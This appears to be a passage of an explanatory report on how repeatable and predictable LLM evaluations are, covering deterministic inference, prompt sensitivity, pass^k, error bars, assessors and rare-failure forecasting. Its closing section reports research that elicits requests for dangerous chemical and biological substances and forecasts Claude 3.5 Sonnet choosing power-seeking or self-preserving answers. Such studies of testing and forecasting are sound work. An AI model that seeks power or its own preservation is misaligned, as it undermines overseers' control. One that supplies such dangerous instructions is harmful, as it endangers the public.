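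The fix is to keep the order of additions the same for every batch size, a property called batch invariance. The lab had to change three operations to do this. The hardest was attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. Standard software might divide a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 to use four available cores. The lab's version always uses parts of 256, with a remainder of 232, however many cores are free. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the new code took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers, though the lab had not tried hard to optimise it.

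Other developers have since built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the new kernels. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an alternative called LLM-42, which checks and redoes tokens only for requests that need identical results, so other requests avoid the overhead. It concludes that exact repetition is a tractable engineering problem and that no fundamental limit prevents it.

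Batch invariance provides repeatability but not reproducibility, as metrology defines those terms. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that a different GPU or software version can still give different results.

### From a rounding error to a wrong answer

A rounding error only matters if it changes which token is most probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such case. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that point on.

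In one test, four small open models ran at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. With the more precise 32-bit format, its accuracy did not vary. The 9-point figure is large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Models that didn't write out long chains of reasoning varied less, probably because they had fewer opportunities to diverge.

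*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these numerical effects are negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1, and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. When the finance office processes a clearly printed invoice, the digits of the amount should have probabilities close to 1, so they should stay the same when the batch changes, even if the wording around them differs.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference altogether. Messing (2026) raises a narrower objection in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, which is that temperature 0 hides a model's uncertainty without removing it. If a model reading an invoice gives £100 a probability of 51% and £700 a probability of 49%, a perfectly repeatable system will enter £100 every time, and the clerk will never find out how close the decision was. An office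 can find out by also running some invoices at a higher temperature.

### Changes that should not matter

People don't always type a request the same way, so a test of repeatability also has to cover changes that don't affect the meaning. In an early study, Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied features such as spacing, capital letters and separators. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these changes moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

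Su and colleagues tried 30 different characters to separate the worked examples in a prompt, changing nothing else. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the gap between the best and worst character was 18 to 29 points for three small open models from 2024. They could rank any of these models first by choosing the character. GPT-4o scored from 79% with "@" down to 33% with "?". Its average was 69% with a standard deviation of 9 points, so the worst character was an extreme case. The gap between best and worst also tends to grow with the number of variants tried, so it is a poor measure for comparing results across papers.

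Changing the order or labels of the answer choices can also change a model's results. Messing cites a finding that minor reorderings moved models by up to eight places on an MMLU leaderboard. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites work by Oh and Demberg in which trivial changes, such as relabelling the options, could make models change their answers more than 70% of the time.

Larger, more capable models still have this problem. Su and colleagues found that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was just as sensitive to the separator as one with 8 billion. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, added typos, stray spaces, padding and paraphrases to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Under the most harmful word-level change for each benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points on average and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning enabled, lost 9.3, while six open models lost between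 7.1 and 9.4. Paraphrases lowered the score by 0.4 points for Opus 4.5 and 5.7 for GPT-5. Letting Opus 4.5 reason step by step made it more accurate, but its average loss under the worst word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Among the open models, a single type of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases.

How much each of these results should worry the finance office depends on what varies in its own work. Scanned invoices contain errors that resemble typos, but the separator between examples is part of the vendor's template and stays the same from day to day. The separator matters when the office compares published scores, because another template might have changed which model scored highest.

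A vendor can also change the system without telling anyone. Su and colleagues note that closed services such as OpenAI's include undisclosed processing steps and may route requests between several models. New drivers and software libraries can alter results as well. The customer can see that an answer has changed, but not why. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording the model, prompts, tools and versions with every trial, but customers can record only the details that the vendor discloses.

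The office can keep a fixed set of 400 invoices and run them through the model every week. If two runs on the same day normally disagree on about three invoices, and Monday's run disagrees with last week's on 30, then something has changed, even if the office can't tell what.

### Counting the tasks that succeed every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether a model fails on the same tasks each time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k to measure this in *τ-bench*, their customer-service benchmark. It is the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits programming, where tests can identify an attempt that works, better than customer service, where a request for a refund gets only one attempt.

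To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs each task n times and counts the successes, c:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the formula gives the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If a model reads an invoice correctly in 6 of 8 runs, its pass^2 on that invoice is 15/28, or about 0.54.

Take two invoice models that are both right 90% of the time. The erratic one has a 90% chance of success on every invoice, so its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The consistent one always succeeds on nine-tenths of the invoices and always fails on the rest, so its pass^8 is 0.90. These are the lowest and highest pass^8 possible for a model with that average. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when tasks differ in their chance of success, pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate raised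 to the power k.

The inequality helps in interpreting published results. In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. The paper rightly presents this as a sign of inconsistency. But if every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so the model must have almost always completed a good number of the tasks.

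Because pass^k mixes ability with consistency, *SEATauBench* (2026) divides it by the average success rate. The erratic model then gets 0.48 and the consistent one gets 1. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates the tasks an agent solves every time from those it solves only sometimes, so a developer can see which tasks to investigate.

All of these figures assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* states explicitly that earlier attempts must leave the outside world unchanged. If the agent pays an invoice in the first run, it faces a different task in the second, so the evaluator has to reset the accounts between runs.

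### Splitting the variance of a score

The same contrast appears in the variance of the results. Score each run as 1 for a right amount and 0 for a wrong one, and let pᵢ be the chance of success on invoice i. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the law of total variance to split the total into a part due to the questions and a part due to repeated runs:

Total variance = Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

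For any model that is right 90% of the time, the total is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Only the split differs.

| Chance of success | pass^8 | Variance between invoices | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every invoice (erratic) | 0.43 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 100% on half, 80% on the other half | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 100% on nine-tenths, 0% on the rest (consistent) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 |

An evaluator can use this split to decide whether to add more runs or more invoices. With N invoices and R runs of each, the variance of the average score is the first part divided by N plus the second part divided by NR. Running each of 400 invoices once gives both models a standard error of √(0.09/400), or 1.5 percentage points. Running each invoice eight times reduces the standard error to 0.5 points for the erratic model but leaves it at 1.5 points for the consistent one.

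Wang found that when evaluators compare two models on the same questions, variation between runs usually accounts for most of the noise, so averaging over several runs makes the comparison more precise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, if the evaluator treats the scores of two typical models near 50% accuracy as independent, they must differ by about 11 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over runs reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

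Wording adds a third part, and this one doesn't shrink as the number of invoices grows. Suppose that different but equally reasonable instructions would move the model's accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure). With one wording and 400 invoices, the standard error is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 points. With 40,000 invoices it is still 2.0. Dividing the original 400 invoices among four wordings gives √(1.5² + 2²/4) = 1.8 points, at no extra cost. (This ignores any tendency for particular wordings to suit particular invoices, which needs a term of its own.)

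Estimates of how much wording matters differ widely. Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance to wording for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones, with MMLU among the most affected benchmarks. Messing, also using MMLU, attributes only 2.7% of the variance to wording. Accuracy across his four wordings ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%.

Romanou and colleagues damaged or rewrote the questions, while Messing kept the questions intact and varied the instructions around them. Romanou and colleagues counted every change in correctness on a question as an effect of the prompt. They ran each version once, so their figure includes ordinary variation between runs, and they describe it as an upper bound. Messing's percentage is a share of the uncertainty in the *average* score, where changes that help on some questions and hurt on others largely cancel out. *Brittlebench*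 is more useful to an office that wants to know whether a typo could cause an error in one particular payment, while Messing's figure is the better guide to how far an MMLU average would move under new instructions.

When another model grades the answers, the choice of grader can affect the result more than any of this. Messing had three models judge 141 replies from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 17%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%.

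### What NIST AI 800-3 changes in an error bar

The US standards institute NIST addressed part of this problem in February 2026 in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3). The paper distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

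Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different error bars. The usual method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, explains that this gives too wide an error bar for benchmark accuracy. The method is valid for generalized accuracy, although more runs per question can make the estimate more precise.

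For the consistent invoice model, the usual method gives a score of 90% plus or minus 2.9 points on 400 invoices. That margin of error is needed when estimating how well the model will do on other invoices like them. But if repeat runs have shown that its results never change, its score on those 400 is exactly 90%, with no margin of error. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions.

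Keller and colleagues also propose estimating generalized accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a standard tool in other fields. A simple example of the type is:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a − dᵢ

Here p is the chance of a right answer, a is the capability of the AI system and dᵢ is the difficulty of question i. The analysis treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution and estimates its spread. A system with a capability of 2 has an 88% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 3.

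One study applied generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) to the results of 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, but the error bars were narrower. The added precision depends on extra assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check.

A generalized linear mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% accuracy on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. On the tables, they were more consistent when given the same question again, but their accuracy varied more from one question to another, a difference that average accuracy doesn't show.

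Neither error bar covers everything a buyer might care about. The data contain no information about kinds of question that the sample left out, or about other wordings of the instructions if the evaluator used only one.

### The same error every time

Suppose the finance office runs every invoice twice and has a clerk check those where the two amounts differ. If the erratic model's runs are independent, exactly one amount is wrong on 18% of invoices and both are wrong on only 1%, so the check catches most of the errors. If the consistent model repeats the same wrong amounts, its two runs agree on every invoice, including the 10% it misreads, so the check catches none of its errors, even though its pass^8 is more than twice the erratic model's.

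Current agents fail consistently on some tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its multi-stage data analysis tasks. In one category of 18 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash failed every task on all three attempts. It would have received a perfect score in that category if the only criterion were whether its results agreed from run to run.

Better kernels and more runs can't expose these errors, because the results don't vary between runs. The clerk has to compare the amounts with an answer key. Until the clerk finds a pattern that way, the consistent model's failures are as hard to predict as the erratic model's.

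## Predicting success or failure on a single task

To predict the consistent invoice model's errors, the clerk has to find out what the misread invoices have in common. The clerk might first guess that the model fails on invoices people find hard, such as a smudged scan with an unfamiliar layout. If that were true, the clerk could predict its errors without seeing any test results.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar guess on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks included adding numbers, solving anagrams and answering science questions. Each problem had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, an estimate of how likely people thought the average person was to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120, for example, scored about 35.

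The models made more errors on tasks that people considered harder, but they also kept failing on very easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest tasks, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on tasks of medium or high difficulty. The clearest exception was GPT-4, which was almost always right on science questions of low to medium difficulty. The newer models also gave users less warning when they failed, because they produced plausible wrong answers where older models had often produced something that was plainly not an answer.

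Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues left out models that use tools or reason at length, so their figures may not hold for current systems. Still, a clerk who trusted one of the tested models on every invoice that looked easy would have let errors through, so a better forecast has to use the model's own past results.

### Building an assessor

An assessor is a separate model that learns to predict whether another model will succeed on a given task. The finance office could build one in five steps:

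1. Run the invoice model on, say, 2,000 past invoices for which the office knows the right amounts.
2. Record a 1 for each right amount and a 0 for each wrong one.
3. Describe each invoice with features that are available before the model runs, such as the scan's resolution, the type of supplier and whether there is any handwriting. For ordinary text, researchers often use an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the content of a passage.
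4. Train a classifier on 1,500 of the invoices to turn the features into a probability of success.
5. Compare its forecasts with the results on the other 500, and then on a different kind of invoice, such as those from foreign suppliers.

Besides the Brier score, researchers usually report two measures for the last step. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Invoice model C was right on 95% of invoices from regular suppliers and 65% of those from new suppliers, so an assessor that uses only the type of supplier has an AUROC of 0.73.

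Expected calibration error measures how closely forecast probabilities match actual success rates. The evaluator groups similar forecasts, finds the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. An assessor that always forecasts the overall success rate has almost no calibration error on familiar invoices, but its AUROC is 0.5.

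### How much work the office can hand over

Neither measure shows how many invoices the office can safely leave to the model. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a benchmark that scores a language model and an assessor as a pair. The user first sets an error tolerance, the highest share of errors they will accept among the answers they use. Tasks whose forecast is below a threshold are rejected, for instance by giving them to a person. The predictably valid region is the share of tasks that remain at the lowest threshold that keeps errors within the tolerance.

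Suppose an assessor ranks ten invoices from the highest forecast to the lowest. Model D gets seven right, missing the fifth, eighth and tenth. Model E gets only the top six right.

| Invoices accepted, from the top | Model D: errors | Model D: error rate | Model E: errors | Model E: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 4 | 40% |
| 8 | 2 | 25% | 2 | 25% |
| 7 | 1 | 14% | 1 | 14% |
| 6 | 1 | 17% | 0 | 0% |
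| 4 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

With a tolerance of 20%, the office can accept seven invoices from either model, so both regions are 70%. With a tolerance of 10%, it can accept only four from D but six from E, even though E is less accurate.

In practice, the office would have to pick the threshold on one batch of invoices and check on another that the error rate holds.

PredictaBoard doesn't let the assessor use the model's answers. This avoids running the model on tasks that it will probably fail, and prevents a model that has learned to write persuasive wrong answers from misleading the assessor. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which using small language models to forecast the success of larger ones on certain tasks almost halved both the errors and the computing costs.

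Their own baseline experiments used the results of 41 models, including three versions of GPT-4o, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They gave each model 12 assessors, one for each combination of four kinds of embedding and three kinds of classifier. Most of the assessors were little better than chance. A few reached an AUROC of nearly 0.7, slightly less than the office would get for model C from knowing the type of supplier.

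The best pairs had a fairly large valid region at a tolerance of 20%. This is a modest result, because the most accurate model already answered 75% of the questions correctly without any rejections. The region shrank sharply at a tolerance of 10%, and it almost disappeared for every assessor at tolerances stricter than 5%. An office that can't accept one wrong payment in 20 would have had almost no use for these pairs.

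Pacchiardi and colleagues also examined the worst forecasts that one of the best assessors made for GPT-4o. When the assessor confidently predicted success but GPT-4o was wrong, the questions were short and many looked straightforward. When the assessor predicted failure but GPT-4o was right, many of the questions were very long and about law or engineering. The researchers conclude that the forecasts were reasonable and attribute the errors to GPT-4o's behavior. But the same pattern would appear if the assessor had mainly learned that long questions are hard, and better features would then improve its forecasts.

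### Rating what a task demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; final version in *Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced embeddings with ratings of what makes a task hard.

They use 18 scales, each of which starts at 0 (no demand) and currently goes up to "5+". Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge such as natural science. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has secretly moved could be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

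The remaining scales are atypicality and volume. Atypicality is how unlikely the task is to have appeared online or in a textbook, where a model could have memorised it. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the task. Putting ten easy sums in one question raises the volume without making any sum harder, but a model with a 95% chance of getting each sum right would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance of getting the answer wrong by guessing, which is 75% for a question with four options.

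GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each of the 18 scales, using written rubrics with three example tasks for each level. Five people also rated a sample and then worked towards a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. This is evidence that people and GPT-4o apply the rubrics in much the same way. It can't show that the levels are correct, because there is no ground truth for them, according to the 2025 version.

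The next step is to fit a model's ability profile, which has one number per scale. For knowledge of natural science, the evaluator keeps only the questions on which no other demand is higher, so that natural science is the likeliest reason for a failure. The evaluator then calculates the success rate at each level and fits an S-shaped curve through the results. A simple version of the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

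Here p is the chance of success, d is the demand level and k is how steeply that chance falls as demand rises. The ability, a, is the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 on this scale. If k were 1.5 (an invented value), the model would succeed on 88% of questions at level 3 and 26% at level 5.

A model's ability depends less on which questions are in the test than its average score does. Llama averaged 62% on the roughly 3,800 questions behind this curve. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would push its average below 40% but leave its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, unchanged. The estimate also doesn't depend on which other models took the test. Abilities above 5 are less certain because they depend partly on an assumption. The questions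 stop at level 5, so the researchers extend the curve by assuming a success rate of zero at level 20 and giving that point half of the total weight in the fit.

Comparing a model's ability profile with a benchmark's demands can explain results that look contradictory. One 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems that typically demand levels 2 and 1 on those scales. On OlymMATH Hard, where the demands are around 4 or 5, it scored 13.3%. It did slightly worse on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, than on OlymMATH Easy (59.1% compared with 61.8%), although GPQA demands less reasoning. This is probably because GPQA requires more scientific knowledge.

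To predict success or failure on single questions, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained an assessor for each of 15 language models on the 19 numbers. Each assessor was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They compared it with a random forest that used word embeddings and with a small Llama model trained on the full text of the questions. In the table, "familiar" means new questions from tasks that also appeared in the training data, and "new" means questions from tasks that did not. The averages give more weight to the more accurate language models.

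| Assessor's input | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, new | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, new | Training time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 4 seconds |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.032 | 0.047 | 160 seconds |
| Full question text | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.043 | 0.075 | 300 hours |

On familiar tasks, predictions from the ratings separated successes from failures as well as predictions from the full text did, and they were better calibrated. The training times don't include rating the questions, which has to be done only once for all models. The random forests were trained on a laptop processor and Llama on a GPU, so the times are not directly comparable.

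Even the embeddings did much better here than in PredictaBoard, where the best assessors came close to 0.7. This is probably partly because PredictaBoard's main test uses a single exam, whereas GPT-4o's scores on the 20 benchmarks here ranged from 27% to 99%. An assessor can do well on such a mixture just by recognising the benchmark. For example, if half the questions come from a benchmark where the model is right 95% of the time and half from one where it is right 50% of the time, an assessor that uses only the benchmark each question comes from has an AUROC of 0.78. The finance office has only invoices, so it should expect a result closer to PredictaBoard's unless its invoices also differ widely in difficulty.

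### New kinds of task and new models

A common objection to assessors is that they work only on tasks like those they were trained on. When Pacchiardi and colleagues tested assessors trained on MMLU-Pro with BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the valid regions shrank further. The pairs that did best on BIG-Bench Hard weren't those that had done best on MMLU-Pro, so a buyer couldn't have picked them from the MMLU-Pro results.

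Demand ratings partly solve the problem of predicting results on unfamiliar kinds of tasks. A question about tax law and one about chemistry share few words, but both can require level 4 reasoning, so a pattern learned from one can apply to the other. When Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues withheld whole benchmarks from training, the rating-based assessor still had an AUROC of 0.75 and a calibration error of 0.04, while the other two got much worse. The rating-based assessor's AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for the models that reason at length, but by at most 0.06 for the rest.

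They suggest that training data covering more combinations of demands would make forecasts for new tasks as good as those for familiar ones. This is still a hypothesis. Their test was also fairly easy, because the withheld benchmarks still consisted of written questions with answers that a computer could grade. A task such as entering invoices into an accounting system differs more from the training data than those benchmarks did.

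Knowing the type of supplier or the subject of a task isn't enough to judge how well an assessor will transfer. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports very large differences in performance between prediction tasks built from the same dataset. If this also holds for invoices, a model that reads the amount due accurately might still be poor at predicting which invoices a supplier will dispute, so the office would have to test the two jobs separately.

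An assessor can also become outdated when the model it assesses is updated. The update can fix old errors and introduce new ones, so the office's 2,000 recorded results may no longer describe the model's performance. Retraining the assessor takes little time, but running the updated model on all the invoices again can be expensive.

One way to reduce this testing is to train a single assessor on results from many models. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes an assessor of this kind, which predicts a new model's success on a task from the task's features and the model's results on a small set of reference tasks. On tasks similar to those used in training, it did about as well as assessors built for one model, which need many more results from that model. The office could therefore run 100 reference invoices after each update instead of 2,000, if it had results from enough earlier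 models to train the assessor.

Demand ratings also reduce the work of keeping predictions up to date, because they describe the tasks and so don't change when a new model comes out. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues got nearly the same ability profiles from a smaller set of questions with less overlap in their demands. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same scales to choose small subsets of a benchmark for testing.

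Neither reply helps if the questions become too easy for newer models. Even at level 5, the best models in the study kept a success rate well above zero, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, dates from 2024. A newer model might get almost every question right, which would leave the assessor few failures to train on. The 2026 version acknowledges that the scales will need higher levels. Someone will have to write and rate harder questions each time models improve this much, and GPT-4o may not be able to rate them well.

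### Asking the model how confident it is

An evaluator can use a model's own confidence to predict whether it will succeed, without a separate assessor, and this confidence is available for every new release. The evaluator can use the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in its answer, ask the model for a percentage, or ask the same question several times and count how many answers have the same meaning. All three methods normally require running the model first.

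Researchers can also train a model to predict whether it will succeed before it answers. *PredictaBoard* cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which models did this fairly well but had trouble with new kinds of task. The main objection to assessors therefore applies to self-prediction too.

The evidence suggests that an outside assessor predicts a model's results more accurately than the model's own confidence does. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) reports that Schellaert and colleagues found this in 2024 across more than 100 tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite another study, which found that different ways of extracting confidence from a model agreed poorly with each other and only partly indicated whether the model was right. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make its confidence even less accurate.

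A language model's confidence can be useful even when its stated probabilities are wrong. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, language models estimated the probability of an outcome for individual cases. Their probabilities were usually poorly calibrated, but on many tasks their predictions were more accurate when the probability was closer to 0 or 1. The models' ratings of their own skill at a whole task, based on a description of it, were much less reliable. A finance office could therefore have a clerk check the invoices on which a model is least confident, even if answers given 90% confidence aren't right 90% of the time. But it shouldn't choose a model based on the model's rating of its own skill at reading invoices.

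The office can also use both methods. It can use the assessor to choose which invoices to send to the model, and the clerk can then use the model's confidence to help decide which of its amounts to check.

### When agents rate their own work

Rabanser and colleagues, who scored agents on their self-reported confidence, treat predictability as one of four dimensions of reliability. They took these dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined 12 metrics to measure them.

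Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources. The outcome score for each task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in six of eight runs scores 0.25, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Robustness compares accuracy under normal conditions with accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, the score is 72/80 = 0.9.

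The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are. An agent that breaks rules on 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average can hide rare but severe harm. An agent that did the worst possible damage on one task in 100 would still have a safety score of 0.99.

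The three metrics for predictability are calibration, discrimination and 1 minus the Brier score. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on five tasks and gets four right, then states 60% on another five and gets two right. Its confidence differs from its success rate by 0.10 on the first five and 0.20 on the second, so the average gap is 0.15 and the calibration score is 0.85. The Brier score is 0.225, so the third metric is 0.775.

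Discrimination depends on how ties in confidence are counted. Pairing each of the six successes with each of the four failures gives 24 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, and the two are equal in ten. The paper's formula gives no credit for ties, so the result is 12/24 = 0.50. The usual AUROC counts each tie as half, which gives 17/24, or 0.71. The two measures are equivalent only when there are no ties, although the paper treats them as equivalent in general. Agents that state round percentages will produce many ties.

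Only the Brier-based figure counts towards the dimension's score, because it reflects both calibration and discrimination. The agent in this example would score 0.775 for predictability, but that figure alone does not show that its ratings are barely better than the base rate. Always stating 60%, its overall success rate, would have scored 0.76, so the agent's skill is only 0.06.

Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only slightly. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had similar scores, so switching between these vendors would not have helped much. The size of the gap between the two trends is hard to interpret because accuracy and reliability are measured in different units. Robustness scores also can't go above 1, so a model already close to 1 has little room to improve.

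The small gain is still a warning for buyers. Because 1 minus the Brier score tends to rise with accuracy, the reliability score should have risen as models became more accurate, even without progress on predictability.

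## Predicting rare failures, larger models and behaviour after release

The forecasts described so far concern how a tested model will behave on tasks similar to those in the test. Developers and buyers often need other forecasts too, such as how common a failure is when it has never appeared in testing, what a larger model will be able to do once it is trained, or how a model will behave after its public release.

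### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Suppose the finance office is worried that the model will pay an invoice twice, and the vendor reports that this never happened in 3,000 tests. If the true rate of double payments is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time, set this chance to 0.05:

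(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean tests, the vendor can state with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. If customers run a million invoices a day through the model, that still allows up to 1,000 double payments a day.

The bound is only an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower. But if the rate were 1 in 10,000, a test of this size would find no failures 74% of the time, and customers would see about 100 double payments a day. The vendor would need three million tests without a failure to lower the bound to 1 in a million.

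The tests must also be independent and resemble the invoices that customers will send. If the model does the same thing every time it sees an invoice, running 300 invoices ten times each counts as only 300 tests, and the bound rises to 1 in 100. If the vendor's checks catch only half of all double payments, the bound for the original test doubles to 1 in 500.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

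*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a harmful reply. This gives more information than a single reply, which shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. A prompt that has never produced a harmful reply may still have a small chance of doing so. For one specific reply, the researchers can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model gives to that reply's tokens, without waiting for the reply to appear. If many different replies would be harmful, they have to sample replies repeatedly and count the harmful ones, which takes much more computation.

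Most of the risk usually comes from a few prompts, so the forecast uses only the ten riskiest in the sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. This is roughly what to expect from the riskiest of n prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests a formula for large n:

−ln Q(n) = A × n^(−k)

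The researchers estimate the constants A and k from the ten riskiest prompts and then put in the number of prompts they expect after release.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). With ten times as many prompts, the size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. According to the formula, each further tenfold increase in prompts reduces it by a third of its remaining size.

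| Number of prompts | Chance for the riskiest prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer who sampled one reply to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Small risks can also add up even when no single prompt is dangerous. The chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that prompt i elicits a harmful reply and Π denotes the product over all prompts. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, the overall chance is 63%.

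Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the whole sample, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The new method was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of its other forecasts must have been off by factors in the thousands. Most of these errors concerned very small probabilities. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error, and the new method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

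They also forecast whether different instructions from an application's developer would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 in the cases where a developer would need a forecast, because nothing in the sample had pushed that probability above 50%. The simpler method's error in those cases was 0.18, so the advantage was modest. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be weak evidence of what a model does in open-ended work.

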